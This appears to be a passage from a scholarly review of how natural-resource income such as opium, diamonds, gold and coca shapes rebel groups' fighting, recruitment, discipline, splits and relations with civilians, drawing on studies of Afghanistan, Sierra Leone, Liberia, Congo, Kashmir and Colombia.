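We can't determine from Angola's history how much fighting each extra dollar bought. The best evidence on that comes from Afghanistan. In *Rebel Capacity, Intelligence Gathering, and Combat Tactics*, Sonin and Wright studied the Taliban's war against the government and its foreign allies in 398 districts between 2006 and 2014. They used declassified American military records of the time, place and type of hundreds of thousands of combat events.

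The Taliban's finances suited this kind of study because good growing conditions in a district in spring gave the local Taliban more money for the summer. Farmers harvested opium between April and June, and Taliban fighters taxed it at about 10% and issued receipts. District commanders kept most of the money and spent it on weapons, wages and informants in the fighting season, which ran until late September.

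Sonin and Wright predicted each district's opium output from its rainfall, temperature and soil. They adjusted the prediction for the previous year's national harvest, since a large harvest lowers the next year's price. They then compared each district with itself over time, as the studies of coffee and oil prices did. Soil and weather don't depend on who is winning the war, so more fighting could not have caused better growing conditions.

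When conditions for opium improved by one standard deviation, combat in the following fighting season rose by 0.2 standard deviations and roadside bombings by 0.25. Close-range gunfights also increased, though that result is significant only at the 10% level. Mortar and rocket attacks, which fighters can launch from a distance, did not change.

The attacks also became more sophisticated. Attacks on several targets at once rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and the use of fake bombs to mislead troops by 0.24. Soldiers reported more new tactics, and infiltrators inside the Afghan security forces carried out more attacks. More attacks damaged vehicles or caused casualties, including among the better-protected foreign troops.

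Sonin and Wright think that the Taliban used some of the money to find out where their enemies were vulnerable. Suppose a government has ten posts and enough troops to guard five. Rebels who choose a post at random will find an unguarded one half the time. If they have an informant who is right about each post 80% of the time, about 80% of the posts the informant calls unguarded will be unguarded, so it makes sense for the rebels to concentrate their attacks on those posts.

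The data broadly fit this account. In 2006, the military recorded Taliban surveillance in 70 of the 398 districts, and opium income increased combat most in those 70. In the others, its effect on close-range fighting was near zero. But the records include only the surveillance that soldiers noticed. Those districts may also be where the Taliban were already well organised, and a well-organised group would probably use money better in many ways besides paying informants.

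A good harvest also raises farmers' incomes. Under the opportunity-cost theory, that should have reduced violence, so the increase suggests that the Taliban's own income mattered more. The study may understate the effect, because the Taliban's finance committee sent part of the revenue to districts that grew little opium. Attacks there would have risen too, narrowing the difference that Sonin and Wright measured.

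The Taliban had not won by 2014, despite a record area under opium that year. They took Kabul in August 2021, as American forces were leaving. Opium revenue helped them remain a serious opponent until then, but their victory also depended on the American decision to withdraw, which that revenue could not secure.

### Gold on both sides in Sudan

Most of the opium revenue that mattered for the war in Afghanistan went to one side, but in Sudan both sides have gold. Sudan's war began in April 2023 between the army, led by Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of Darfur's militias and is led by Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo. The RSF and companies linked to Dagalo's family had profited from Darfur's gold for years before the war. The army's government taxes and exports gold from the north and east. Artisanal miners dig most of the gold, and traders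 on both sides have sold much of theirs in the United Arab Emirates.

The gold trade is hard to block and the mines are spread over a large country, so neither side can easily cut off the other's income. The rise in the gold price since the start of 2025 has also made each mine more valuable.

This resembles the case in Fearon's model in which both sides have an income from the war and neither needs a good chance of winning to continue. By the middle of 2025, Sudan's war had also lasted longer than the 2.1-year median for coup-related wars, which Fearon defines as wars between groups led by recent members of the government who want to control the state. The war fits this definition because Burhan and Dagalo had ruled together after the coup of October 2021.

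However, the model fits Sudan imperfectly because it describes a government and a region bargaining over autonomy, while Burhan and Dagalo went to war over command of the armed forces and control of the state. Gold has not given either side a decisive advantage. The army recaptured Khartoum in March 2025, and the RSF took El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur, that October.

Foreign support could also explain why the war has lasted so long. UN investigators and others have accused the Emirates of arming the RSF, which the Emirates deny, and the army has received weapons from several governments. Because both sides have had gold and foreign weapons at the same time, it is very hard to separate their effects. If the weapons supplies had stopped while the gold trade continued, the course of the war might have shown how far gold alone could sustain the fighting.

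## How does easy money change who joins?

Weinstein (2005), in *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment*, argued that rebel groups suffer from a "resource curse" of their own. In his account, groups that can pay fill up with opportunists who care little about the group's long-term aims, while groups that can't pay attract people who are willing to wait for rewards. Dividing UNITA's diamond revenue by the cost of a fighter therefore gives a headcount, but by his argument it would be badly wrong to assume that those fighters are all equally good.

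Weinstein (2007) argues in *Inside Rebellion* that easy money draws less committed recruits into a rebel group. A rebel leader needs people who will obey orders and put up with months of danger for little reward. Recruits know how committed they are, but the leader can't see it, and anyone can claim to be devoted. Weinstein calls the committed recruits "investors", because they accept hardship now in return for rewards later, and the others "consumers", because they want something soon. If the leader offers cash or loot, both kinds come forward. If he can offer only a share in a future victory, most of the consumers stay at home, and he gets a committed group without having to judge each recruit.

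Economists call this problem adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the wrong applicants because the recruiter cannot see who is committed. Controlling people who have already joined is a different problem. Gates (2002), in *Recruitment and Allegiance*, modelled both recruitment and desertion, and concluded that geography, ethnicity and ideology affect whether a leader can keep his fighters. Weinstein later asked how the group's money affects who tries to join.

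### A pool of 1,000 recruits

An example with invented numbers shows how pay changes the mix of recruits. Suppose a district has 200 committed potential recruits and 800 uncommitted ones. The cost of joining, counting both danger and lost earnings, varies from person to person and is spread evenly between 50 and 150 a month in each group. The committed recruits value the promise of victory at 60 a month, and the others don't value it. People join if their pay plus the value they put on the promise covers their costs.

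| Monthly pay | Committed recruits | Uncommitted recruits | Total | Committed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| 30 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100% |
| 60 | 140 | 80 | 220 | 64% |
| 90 | 200 | 320 | 520 | 38% |
| 120 | 200 | 560 | 760 | 26% |

Higher pay raises the number of committed recruits from 20 to 200, because people who believe in a cause also have families to feed. At a pay of 90, the leader gets every committed person in the district, but he also gets 320 others and can't tell the two groups apart.

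A leader with a diamond mine could avoid this by paying 30 and spending the rest on weapons. Weinstein argues that leaders often don't because of competition. Where money is easy to get, several groups can organise at once, and a leader who spends years on political work may lose to one who simply hires fighters. This explanation seems plausible for a contested diamond field, but less so for a group that has a region to itself.

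Poverty doesn't guarantee good recruits either. If the committed people in the example expect the leader to break his promise to them after he wins, nobody will join without pay. Weinstein thinks leaders can make such promises believable through shared ethnicity, religion or ideology, and networks of people who already trust each other. He calls these social endowments. Economic endowments are money and goods from natural resources, taxes, crime or a foreign patron. A leader with neither will struggle to start a rebellion.

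### From recruitment to abuse

Weinstein expects the mix of recruits to affect how the group behaves for the rest of the war. Commanders whose fighters joined for gain can't easily punish looting, because the fighters came for loot and may leave if they can't take it. These commanders tend to tolerate indiscipline but keep control of military strategy. When fighters share a cause, commanders can rely more on common norms and leave more decisions to local units.

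Villagers who expect the rebels to rob them whatever they do have no reason to cooperate, so the rebels take food by force. Rebels without local ties also make more mistakes about who is informing on them and punish the wrong people. Some villagers then resist or help the army, which leads to reprisals and more resistance. Weinstein thinks this pattern is very hard to reverse. A disciplined group can deteriorate if a shock changes its membership, but an abusive one rarely improves, because it can't easily replace its fighters or persuade villagers that it has changed.

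Weinstein's account is unusual in attributing violence against civilians to rebels' material strength. In other theories, the cause is military weakness, for instance because rebels who are losing want to show that they can still do harm, or because they don't control the territory they operate in.

### Four groups in three wars

Weinstein based his account on nearly two hundred interviews with fighters and civilians in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru. He compared two groups that organised around social ties with two that organised around money.

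| Group | Main endowment | Recruitment | Discipline | Violence against civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Resistance Army (NRA), Uganda, 1981–86 | Ethnic ties | Village councils helped to choose recruits | Commanders punished abuses | Selective |
| Shining Path, national organisation, Peru, 1980–92 | Communist ideology | Mostly committed believers | Leaders punished mistakes severely | Extensive but mostly selective |
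| Shining Path, Upper Huallaga Valley committee, Peru | Drug trade | Many opportunists | Weak | Selective at first, later indiscriminate |
| Renamo, Mozambique, 1976–92 | Foreign patron | Opportunists and abducted boys | Weak | Indiscriminate and brutal |

The NRA's village councils partly solved the problem of hidden commitment. Villagers elected them, and they used what they knew about their neighbours to keep thieves and lazy people out of the rebel army. They also reported fighters who misbehaved. A leader who hires strangers has no comparable source of information. But the NRA also killed informers who refused to change sides, and one villager recalled the rebels warning his father that they would kill him and his children if he reported them.

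Renamo could have appealed to people's politics. Many in central Mozambique thought the government favoured southern ethnic groups, and its socialist policies threatened their land rights and local customs. But when Renamo reached the village of Maríngue in 1979, its fighters killed seven people in public, accusing them of having relatives who supported the government. They also abducted boys and took food and women. A survivor told Weinstein he understood what the rebels were fighting for but not why they were so brutal.

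The most useful comparison is between two branches of Shining Path in Peru, because they belonged to the same movement and fought the same state. The branch with drug money had worse discipline and treated civilians worse. But the valley where it operated may have differed from the rest of Peru in other ways, and it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the effect of living among people already in the drug trade.

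Disciplined rebels can also kill a great many people, as Shining Path's national organisation did. The war in Peru killed about 69,000, and the rebels' share of the killings was not significantly different from the state's. Shining Path's leaders had chosen violence as a way of cleansing the countryside, and the group's discipline helped them carry it out. Weinstein's theory therefore seems better at explaining whether rebels choose their victims than how many people they kill.

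The four groups Weinstein studied can illustrate his theory, but they are too few to really test it. He also limited his argument to rebels who want to take over the state, who made up 56% of the groups in civil wars since 1945, by a count he cites. Separatists may behave differently, because many of them live among the people they claim to represent.

### Which units abused civilians in Sierra Leone?

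In *Handling and Manhandling Civilians in Civil War*, Humphreys and Weinstein (2006) ran a broader test using interviews with 1,043 former fighters from all five factions in Sierra Leone's civil war. The interviews took place in 2003, a little over a year after the war ended. The two largest factions were the RUF and the Civil Defense Forces (CDF), a militia that fought the RUF. Each fighter answered questions about one randomly chosen period of their service. Humphreys and Weinstein then grouped fighters who had served in the same faction, place and period into approximate units, typically with 5 to 15 respondents each.

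Because a war crimes tribunal was starting work, the researchers asked fighters about their units rather than their own actions. The questions covered how the unit got its food, whether commanders would have punished someone for robbing, raping or mutilating a civilian, and whether the unit offered civilians any education or political training. The researchers combined the answers into an index of abuse from 0 to 1.

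Humphreys and Weinstein found that units were more abusive if more of their members had joined after being promised money or diamonds, if they were ethnically mixed, and if discipline was weak. After accounting for these features, they found that levels of abuse depended little on whether fighters were in their home area, shared an ethnic group with local people or faced a rival force nearby.

The article's coefficient and summary statistics imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in material recruitment went with a little over a third of a standard deviation more abuse, not the roughly one standard deviation it reports. The figure drops to about a sixth when units are compared within the same faction. Much of that drop comes from leaving out the contrast between the RUF and the CDF. The CDF was less likely to offer recruits material rewards, but it also differed from the RUF in many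 other ways.

Discipline had a much larger effect, of about 0.6 standard deviations within factions, partly because the measures of discipline and abuse overlap. The discipline measure was based on whether commanders would punish fighters for stealing from, raping or mutilating members of their own unit, and the abuse index included much the same questions about civilians. When Humphreys and Weinstein removed punishment from the abuse index, the link with discipline shrank by more than half but remained significant. The link with pay was significant only at the 10% level in one version of the analysis and not significant in the other.

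Nearby diamonds did not generally predict abuse. RUF units were relatively restrained in the diamond areas around Kono and most abusive north of Freetown, where they and their allies launched attacks on the capital. This suggests that if money makes rebels abusive, it does so through recruitment and organisation, rather than by making fighters more violent wherever there are resources to loot.

The survey also doesn't show that money attracted a different kind of person. It recorded what recruits were promised, but not how committed they were. Someone who joins for diamonds may be an opportunist from the start, or may conclude from the offer that the group exists to loot. Both would produce the same pattern, but only the first is adverse selection. The RUF and the CDF also drew people of similar ages, ethnic groups, home regions and livelihoods. *Who Fights?* (Humphreys and Weinstein, 2008),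 which uses the same survey, found some support for all the main theories of why people join armed groups. Poor, less educated and politically alienated people were more likely to join either side, so these disadvantages can't by themselves explain why someone became a rebel.

### Recruits who had no choice

Weinstein's argument assumes that people choose whether to join, but many of Sierra Leone's fighters had no choice. The RUF took most of its fighters by force. In the average unit in the survey, 36% of members had been abducted. The measure of recruitment through promises of money or diamonds averaged only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

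Abduction can fill an army with uncommitted fighters even when its leader has no money. In the example of 1,000 recruits, a leader who kidnapped 520 people at random would get about 104 committed fighters and 416 uncommitted ones. That is worse than hiring 520 at a pay of 90, which would get him 200 committed fighters and 320 uncommitted ones. Units in Sierra Leone with more abducted members tended to be more abusive, although this link was weaker in comparisons within factions.

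Humphreys and Weinstein suggest that the leader's own motives could explain the whole pattern. A leader who wants to enrich himself may find few volunteers, so he abducts people and mixes ethnic groups within each unit to make it harder for recruits to plan an escape together. His units would then be mixed, badly disciplined and abusive, like those in the survey, but because of his aims rather than his recruits' greed. Obayashi's theory of recruitment, which he applies to the Tamil Tigers and Uganda's Lord's Resistance Army, includes both coercion and inducement as options. It is probably a better starting point than a theory in which everyone volunteers.

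Some well-funded groups stay disciplined. FARC earned a great deal from cocaine but did not generally pay its fighters a wage, while the paramilitaries it fought often did. The Taliban spent opium money on wages, and their attacks became more sophisticated after good growing seasons. In a passage on Kashmir that Blattman quotes, Paul Staniland argues that groups with strong existing social ties can absorb large sums without losing discipline. Leaders can use wealth to hire opportunists, but they can also spend it in other ways.

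### Do groups that recruit with pay fail?

If paid recruits are less committed, the groups that depend on them should do worse in war. The political scientist Michael Soules tested this with his Rebel Appeals and Incentives Dataset, which covers 232 groups active at some point between 1989 and 2011. He scored each group on a five-point scale, from recruiting entirely with material incentives to recruiting entirely with ideological appeals. He then checked whether the group's conflicts ended in a peace agreement or ceasefire, a rebel victory, a government victory or a decline in fighting.

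Soules found no significant link between how groups recruited and any of these outcomes. Military strength mattered more, since groups that were stronger relative to the government were more likely to win or reach an agreement. The result for victory is very uncertain, probably because few rebels win. Moving one step towards ideology was associated with a 30% higher rate of victory, but the margin of error runs from about 14% lower to almost double. The study therefore doesn't rule out an effect on winning, and Soules says that a null result is not evidence against one.

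His main analysis also holds a group's military strength constant, so if better recruits help a group win by making it stronger, the analysis leaves out part of the effect he was looking for. In separate tests, groups that relied more on ideology were worse at obtaining weapons and had less fighting capacity, but were better at mobilising people. These effects could cancel out. Groups that combined pay and ideology were less likely to be defeated outright than groups that used only one, but no more likely to win.

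Soules's findings weaken the claim that recruiting with pay ruins a rebellion's long-term prospects. Weinstein's account of abuse is largely unaffected, because Soules did not study how groups treated civilians. Some evidence also supports the idea that paid recruits are less loyal. In Colombia, Ben Oppenheim and co-authors found that fighters who had joined for ideological reasons were less likely to desert, but particularly likely to leave if the group abandoned its original aims.

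Weinstein's 2005 article also made the narrower prediction that uncommitted recruits can destroy a rebellion in its early stages. This is hard to test with Soules's data because groups enter datasets like his only once their fighting has killed enough people to count as an armed conflict. A group whose hired fighters deserted in the first few weeks would probably never appear.

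## Why do some armed movements split when money comes in?

Fragmentation occurs when a movement splits into factions that no longer obey one command. It can weaken an armed group more than individual desertion does, because a departing commander can take hundreds of fighters, their weapons and the territory they hold. Money can make fragmentation more or less likely, and the usual explanation is that the effect depends on who in the movement receives it first.

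If a foreign company pays the leader, and he passes on wages, food and ammunition, a commander who disobeys loses all of these. If commanders sell diamonds or tax traders in their own areas, the leader depends on what they send him, and his orders lose force. A commander who is thinking of leaving can compare two sums:

obeying = local income − payments to the leader + pay and weapons from the leader

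leaving = local income − cost of going alone

A commander's cost of leaving the movement includes buying weapons and fighting off former comrades. In the invented example below, that cost is 40, and the leader takes half of each commander's local income.

| | Most money comes through the leader | Commander holds a diamond field | Same field after a price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local income | 20 | 100 | 150 |
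| Payment to the leader | 10 | 50 | 75 |
| Pay and weapons from the leader | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Value of obeying | 90 | 70 | 95 |
| Value of leaving | −20 | 60 | 110 |

The diamond commander stays at the old price and leaves at the new one, although obeying also pays him more than before. The leader could keep him by taking 60 instead of 75. The leader sends back 20, so he would gain 40, which equals the commander's cost of going alone. The leader can never gain more than that for long, however rich the field is. A leader can therefore prevent a split by demanding less or by making it harder to leave, for instance by controlling the border where weapons come in.

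### Three movements in Liberia and Congo

Lidow (2008), in *Feeding Civil War*, calls money that reaches the leader directly "top-down" and money that commanders raise locally "bottom-up". He interviewed people in 22 places in Liberia and four in eastern Congo to find out how well rebel leaders controlled their subordinates. He measured this by whether ordinary traders could sell goods without being robbed, so the study is about discipline and offers only indirect evidence about splits.

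Money flowed from the top down in Charles Taylor's National Patriotic Front of Liberia (NPFL). By the end of 1990, Taylor was earning an estimated $100 million a year from foreign firms, which paid into bank accounts in Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire and Switzerland. He paid some commanders salaries and gave others occasional sums, known as "tokens", on holidays or for completing a task. Commanders also kept whatever they raised locally, so they had little to gain financially by leaving. If Taylor heard that a commander was looting, he sent him to the front or jailed him.

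This worked in most towns but not on the roads between them, where soldiers at remote checkpoints robbed travellers. Lidow's model shows why distance matters. Suppose a commander can tax an area for 10 or loot it for 50, and expects to be transferred soon. A salary of just over 40 will keep him from looting if the leader is sure to find out and stop his pay. If he has a 90% chance of escaping notice, the salary has to exceed 400. (Lidow writes that no salary is enough without effective monitoring, but in his model a large enough salary works unless the leader has no chance of finding out.) A commander who expects to stay for years may not need a salary, because looting destroys what he could tax later.

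Liberians United for Reconciliation and Democracy (LURD), which fought Taylor's government from 1999, received weapons from Guinea but apparently no cash. Its leaders took car engines and other valuables from captured towns and traded them for more weapons at the border. Commanders could therefore expect their superiors to take any goods they left in place, so it was safer to take them first. The leaders banned diamond mining because they feared it would divide the movement, but individual members mined anyway. In August 2003, LURD captured Monrovia's Freeport, whose stores could have funded it for a long time, but soldiers and commanders looted the port for themselves and the leadership got little.

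The National Congress for the Defence of the People (CNDP), a mostly Tutsi movement in eastern Congo, had far less money than Taylor's NPFL but better discipline. Its leader, Laurent Nkunda, received arms from Rwanda, $20,000–30,000 a month from Tutsi supporters, and customs duties from a border crossing. Local commanders collected taxes but also had to ask headquarters for supplies. Lidow attributes the CNDP's better discipline to training, which lasted nine months before the fighting began and about three months afterwards. NPFL recruits got three weeks at first and later none. Soldiers who had trained together cared about their reputations and were expected to report each other, so Nkunda did not have to watch every checkpoint.

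These movements differed in their local ties as well as their funding. Both the NPFL and the CNDP had ties to local people, who could report misconduct, while many Liberians saw LURD as outsiders. Lidow acknowledges that this difference could explain most of what he found.

The CNDP's later history also shows a risk of relying on one channel. In January 2009, Nkunda's chief of staff, Bosco Ntaganda, declared himself leader in Nkunda's place. Rwanda arrested Nkunda that month, and most of the movement followed Ntaganda into the Congolese army. A leader who controls his commanders through a foreign sponsor's support can lose them all at once if the sponsor backs someone else.

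### How the West African factions formed

Liberia's factions fought over diamonds, rubber and timber, but most of their splits seem to have begun as disputes about power. Prince Johnson broke away from Charles Taylor's NPFL in 1990, within months of its invasion and before Taylor's foreign contracts could have brought in much. The United Liberation Movement of Liberia for Democracy (ULIMO), which fought Taylor in the first civil war, split into a mainly Krahn wing and a mainly Mandingo wing in 1994 after a quarrel over posts in a transitional government. Several of Taylor's own representatives in that government broke with him the same year.

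Resources mattered more for what the factions did next. The two wings of ULIMO fought each other for diamond areas in western Liberia. In the south-east, another faction, the Liberia Peace Council, fought the NPFL over land with rubber and timber. Income from these areas may have helped the factions survive and given them a reason not to reunite, even if it did not cause the original quarrels.

LURD also lost fighters to a rival, the Movement for Democracy in Liberia, which emerged in 2003 with support from Côte d'Ivoire. The new group was largely Krahn and took ports that handled Taylor's timber exports. Having a second foreign sponsor available made it easier for these fighters to operate separately from LURD.

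In Sierra Leone, soldiers who seized power in 1997 invited the RUF to join them. West African troops drove both out of Freetown early in 1998, and the alliance broke down. The RUF commander Sam Bockarie detained the soldiers' leader, Johnny Paul Koroma, and took his diamonds. Many of the soldiers then fought under their own commanders, and some formed independent bands, such as the West Side Boys. Bockarie left for Liberia in December 1999 after falling out with the RUF's leader, Foday Sankoh, over disarmament.

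Most of the RUF stayed together after that, although it held some of the richest alluvial diamond fields in the country. One reason may be that it appointed commanders to run the mines in Kono district and sent many of the stones through its leaders to Taylor, who supplied weapons. Lidow's theory allows for this, because he counts diamonds from a single field as top-down revenue if the leader can oversee the digging, but diamonds from many scattered fields as bottom-up. A lootable resource therefore doesn't always give local commanders an independent income.

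### Older ties and new money

Paul Staniland's *Organizing Insurgency* (2012) compares armed groups in Indian-administered Kashmir that received substantial funding, training and other support from Pakistan between 1988 and 2003. Some kept control of their fighters and others did not, which suggests that money from the same source can have very different effects and that money alone does not determine discipline.

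Staniland attributes the difference to the networks the groups grew from. People who worked together in a party or religious organisation before the war already know whom to trust, and can use its branches to pass on orders and check how members spend money. Leaders without such ties have to build a force from local bands, each loyal to its own commander, and new money gives those bands something to fight over. In the passage Blattman quotes, Staniland predicts that groups with weak ties will be militarily ineffective and fight among themselves.

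In *Networks of Rebellion*, Staniland classifies armed groups as integrated, vanguard, parochial or fragmented. An integrated group has a united leadership with firm control over its local units. A vanguard group has a united leadership but weak local roots, while a parochial group has strong local units and a weak centre. A fragmented group is weak at both levels.

In Kashmir, Hizb-ul-Mujahideen could draw on Jamaat-e-Islami, an Islamist party with schools and local branches, and it outlasted most of its rivals. The Jammu and Kashmir Liberation Front (JKLF), which wanted independence, had wide popular support early in the revolt but a much thinner organisation, and it broke up in the mid-1990s. But the JKLF also faced pressures that could have broken up a well-connected group. Pakistan, which wanted Kashmir to join it, shifted its support from the JKLF to Hizb-ul-Mujahideen in the early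 1990s, and India killed or jailed many JKLF leaders.

Sumit Ganguly counted at least a dozen major insurgent groups and dozens of minor ones in Kashmir in the mid-1990s. Many had never belonged to the same movement, so much of the fragmentation didn't come from splits. Mosinger's *Brothers or others in arms* (2018) attributes such patterns to how rebellion spreads through civilian networks. If it spreads only partly through them, several groups may form independently.

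In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining cohesion, fragmentation, and control in insurgent groups*, Staniland (2010) studied 26 groups in nine wars and concluded that money from foreign states and diasporas tends to strengthen central control. He agrees with Lidow about top-down revenue, but they disagree about what matters most. Lidow thinks leaders can create loyalty through training, while Staniland thinks leaders depend heavily on ties that existed before the war.

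Strong ties don't prevent every split. The Tamil Tigers were among the world's most disciplined rebel groups and collected money abroad through a central system. But in March 2004, two years into a ceasefire, their eastern commander, known as Karuna, broke away with several thousand fighters, complaining that northerners held the top posts.

A harder problem for Staniland's theory is measuring ties without knowing what happened later. If a group stays together, historians will probably look for, and usually find, friendships and institutions that held it together.

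### What the comparisons across groups show

Lidow (2016) provides the most direct statistical test of his own argument in *Rebel Abusiveness and Factionalization*, using data on rebel groups that controlled territory at some point between 1980 and 2003. Groups were less likely to split if their leaders had access to financing, and more likely to split if they had lootable resources. Peace talks were also associated with a higher risk. The results were similar when he used the resources each area had before the war, which a later split could not have changed. Lidow says that the data cannot identify causes. The data also omit many splinter factions, so the result could change if the missing ones mostly came from places without lootable resources.

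Fighting between rebel groups is easier to record than splits because it causes deaths that can be counted. Fjelde and Nilsson (2012), in *Rebels against Rebels*, studied 88 groups in 37 conflicts between 1989 and 2007, and 25 of these groups fought another rebel group. They expected resources to cause such fighting because a rival can seize a mine or poppy field by force, but cannot easily take over a group's ethnic or ideological following.

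For an otherwise typical group, drug cultivation in the conflict zone raised the estimated risk of fighting another rebel group from 0.6% to 3.3% a year. The increase is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 10.6 percentage points. Oil seemed to raise the risk slightly and gemstones to lower it, but in the preferred analysis both results are significant only at the 10% level.

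Fjelde and Nilsson suggest that groups may mine gems instead of fighting, or even cooperate. But they measured gem production during the war, and infighting could stop people from mining. That would make mining appear to reduce infighting even if it didn't. The drug measure avoids this problem because it comes from the start of the conflict.

Groups with foreign support were also more likely to fight other rebels. This is consistent with the finding that such support helps a leader control his own commanders, since a well-armed, united group may be more willing to attack its rivals. The study can't show whether money breaks up a united movement, because it includes only conflicts that already had at least two rebel groups. It also records resources for the whole conflict zone, so some groups near a poppy field may have earned nothing from it. *Introducing ViNSAR* (Conrad et al., 2023) has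 since provided data on pairs of rival groups, including threats and public denunciations, which should allow closer tests.

Fjelde and Nilsson (2018), in *The rise of rebel contenders*, found that between 1975 and 2013 new rebel groups were less likely to emerge where existing rebels had ethnic networks or a leftist ideology. This supports Staniland's claim about ties. Negotiations and democratic concessions made new groups more likely.

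Duursma and Fliervoet (2021), in *Fueling factionalism*, argue that peace talks worsen existing divisions. Rebel groups in their data were about five times more likely to fragment in years when they were in a peace process. But talks may be more common with groups that are already weakening. Duursma and Fliervoet also note that another study, of ethnic movements, found a link between mediation and fragmentation that disappeared once it controlled for other factors.

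### Did the money come before the split?

Division within a movement could cause local looting. A leader who has lost control can't stop his commanders from selling diamonds, so looting and factions would appear together even if the money had caused neither. LURD's history makes this plausible. Its founders excluded ULIMO's old leaders because they thought them too divisive, so they were worried about division before they had any diamonds to sell.

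Colombia is a better test, because FARC had been united for decades and drug money alone had not split it. Wyer (2024) reports in *Peace Versus Profit* that by the late 1990s FARC was earning hundreds of millions of dollars a year from cocaine, and that local units rarely defied the leadership.

The 2016 peace agreement changed what commanders gained by obeying. Former top commanders received seats in the legislature or posts in a new party. Lower-ranking commanders had to give up their weapons and cocaine income for much smaller benefits. In the invented example, the commander with the richer diamond field would face a similar choice between 110 and a modest pension.

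About 95% of FARC's roughly 14,000 members demobilised, including every member of its highest body, the Secretariat. But low-level commanders had formed two splinter groups by the summer of 2016, and there were about a dozen by the end of 2017. Within five years of the peace agreement, the splinter groups had 5,200 members and operated in nearly half of FARC's former territory.

Wyer compared 260 municipalities where FARC had been present in 2012. Those with significant coca cultivation before the peace agreement were 27 percentage points more likely to have a splinter group by 2020. When he weighted the municipalities to be similar in wealth, population, terrain and location, the difference was 37 points (95% confidence interval 17 to 58). He got similar results using coca cultivation predicted from soil and weather, which disputes inside FARC could not have affected. Rough terrain and distance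 from army bases did not explain the pattern. Popular support for FARC's political wing may have played some part, but the link with drugs remained strong.

This is the best evidence that local income helps cause splits, although it comes from one country at one unusual moment. The data show where splinter groups were present, but some may have formed elsewhere and moved into coca areas. Wyer repeated the analysis for 2017, closer to the first splits, but that still doesn't show where each group began. Even if some groups moved, they seem to have gone where they could fund themselves.

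Iván Márquez was the first member of the Secretariat, FARC's top leadership, to defect. He left only in August 2019, when the splinter groups already had about 3,400 members. He tried to bring them under his command, but many of their commanders refused. They already had their own fighters and income, so even a leader of his rank had little to offer them.

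## When do farmers and miners side with the group that taxes them?

The commanders who broke away from FARC could fund themselves with coca only as long as farmers kept growing it. Those farmers might see the armed men who taxed them as protectors, robbers, or both. Their opinion matters to the armed men because villagers usually know who the guerrillas are and where they sleep, and an army that can get villagers to talk has a large advantage.

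Vanda Felbab-Brown (2010), in *Shooting Up*, argued that rebels who protect an illegal crop earn both money and support, which she calls political capital. According to *The Complexities of the Drug-Conflict Nexus*, her summary for the Brookings Institution, rebels gain this support by keeping the government from destroying the crop, which may be a family's only reliable income. Sometimes they also settle disputes, spend drug money on clinics, or make traffickers pay farmers better prices. In return, farmers keep quiet when the army asks questions. Felbab-Brown thinks this loyalty is often thin, but the farmers' silence may be enough for the rebels.

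Rebels gain more support in poor regions, where farmers have fewer other ways to earn a living and so need more protection. They also gain more when the crop takes more labour, because more families then depend on it, where traffickers are violent, and where the government destroys crops. Felbab-Brown adds in *Transnational Drug Enterprises* that a trade that employs few people can still bring some support, but she expects less of it.

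Weinstein's account of recruitment suggests that a commander has less reason to care what villagers think of him if drug money buys his food and weapons and attracts his fighters. Political scientists similarly argue that oil-rich governments can fund themselves without taxing their citizens and so don't have to answer to them.

The disagreement is largely about whose work produces the money. A group that taxes coca leaf needs the farmers' consent, as Le Billon argued of diffuse resources, while one that extorts money from an oil company does not. FARC opposed coca in the late 1970s but gave way when it risked losing the farmers who grew it. But a group that taxes airstrips and cocaine laboratories deals with far fewer people, so some commanders who profit from coca could be indifferent to the farmers who grow it.

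Peru's Upper Huallaga Valley fits both accounts. The Shining Path committee that Weinstein studied there had drug money and abused civilians. But the valley's coca farmers also had good reason to want an armed protector, because the government was uprooting their crop and traffickers were cheating them. In 1989 the area's commander, General Alberto Arciniega, told his troops to leave the growers alone and fight the guerrillas. Farmers became more willing to help the army, but Arciniega lost his post within a year amid accusations that he tolerated trafficking. This is only one episode, and the army was also fighting harder, but it suggests that many farmers had wanted protection more than revolution.

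### Bandits who stay

The economist Mancur Olson used the term "stationary bandit" for an armed ruler who stays in one place and taxes it instead of robbing it and moving on. If a village produces 100 a year, a raider who takes everything gets 100 once. A stationary bandit who takes 30 a year collects 120 over four years, if the villagers keep working and he is still there to tax them. So he has a reason to leave them part of what they produce and to keep other robbers out.

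Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, studied when armed groups in eastern Congo settled down in this way. His ten surveyors spent about a week in each of 239 villages. They worked with village elders and people who knew the mining trade to reconstruct who controlled the village and its mines in each year from 1995 to 2013, and what those groups taxed. Memories going back almost two decades are unreliable, so the surveyors checked these histories against private interviews with households.

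The region's two main minerals are gold and coltan, an ore used in electronics. Coltan is easier to tax because it is harder to hide. A miner can dig about 20 kilograms of it a day, and porters carry it out in bags of up to 75 kilograms. A gold miner finds a few grams on a good day and can hide them in his clothes or swallow them.

In 2000, partly because Sony was about to release the PlayStation 2, electronics suppliers rushed to buy coltan, and its price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price rise first led to more violence, with the share of coltan-producing municipalities attacked rising by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points for gold-producing ones. But armed groups also settled at the coltan mines, where they set up customs posts on the paths out, took a share of each load, and protected the miners. This happened mainly near airstrips,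 because traders flew most of the coltan out.

When the gold price rose sharply after 2006, customs posts were of little use. Armed groups settled instead in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their money, which were on average a ten-hour walk from the mine. They sold permits to work at the mines, charged a tax on each adult and taxed sales in the food market. These taxes are harder to collect than a toll on a sack of ore, so the groups created village administrations and courts.

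The estimated effects are moderate. Doubling the world price of coltan raised an index of settlement, taxation and protection at coltan mines by 0.16 standard deviations, and doubling the gold price raised a similar index in gold villages by 0.33. The two minerals boomed at different times, when different groups were active. Militias and foreign-linked rebels responded to the coltan price, while soldiers running illegal rackets from inside the Congolese army accounted for much of the response to gold. The difference in groups may explain part of the contrast between the minerals, but Sánchez de la Sierra found that the higher gold price still led to more elaborate taxes after he accounted for it.

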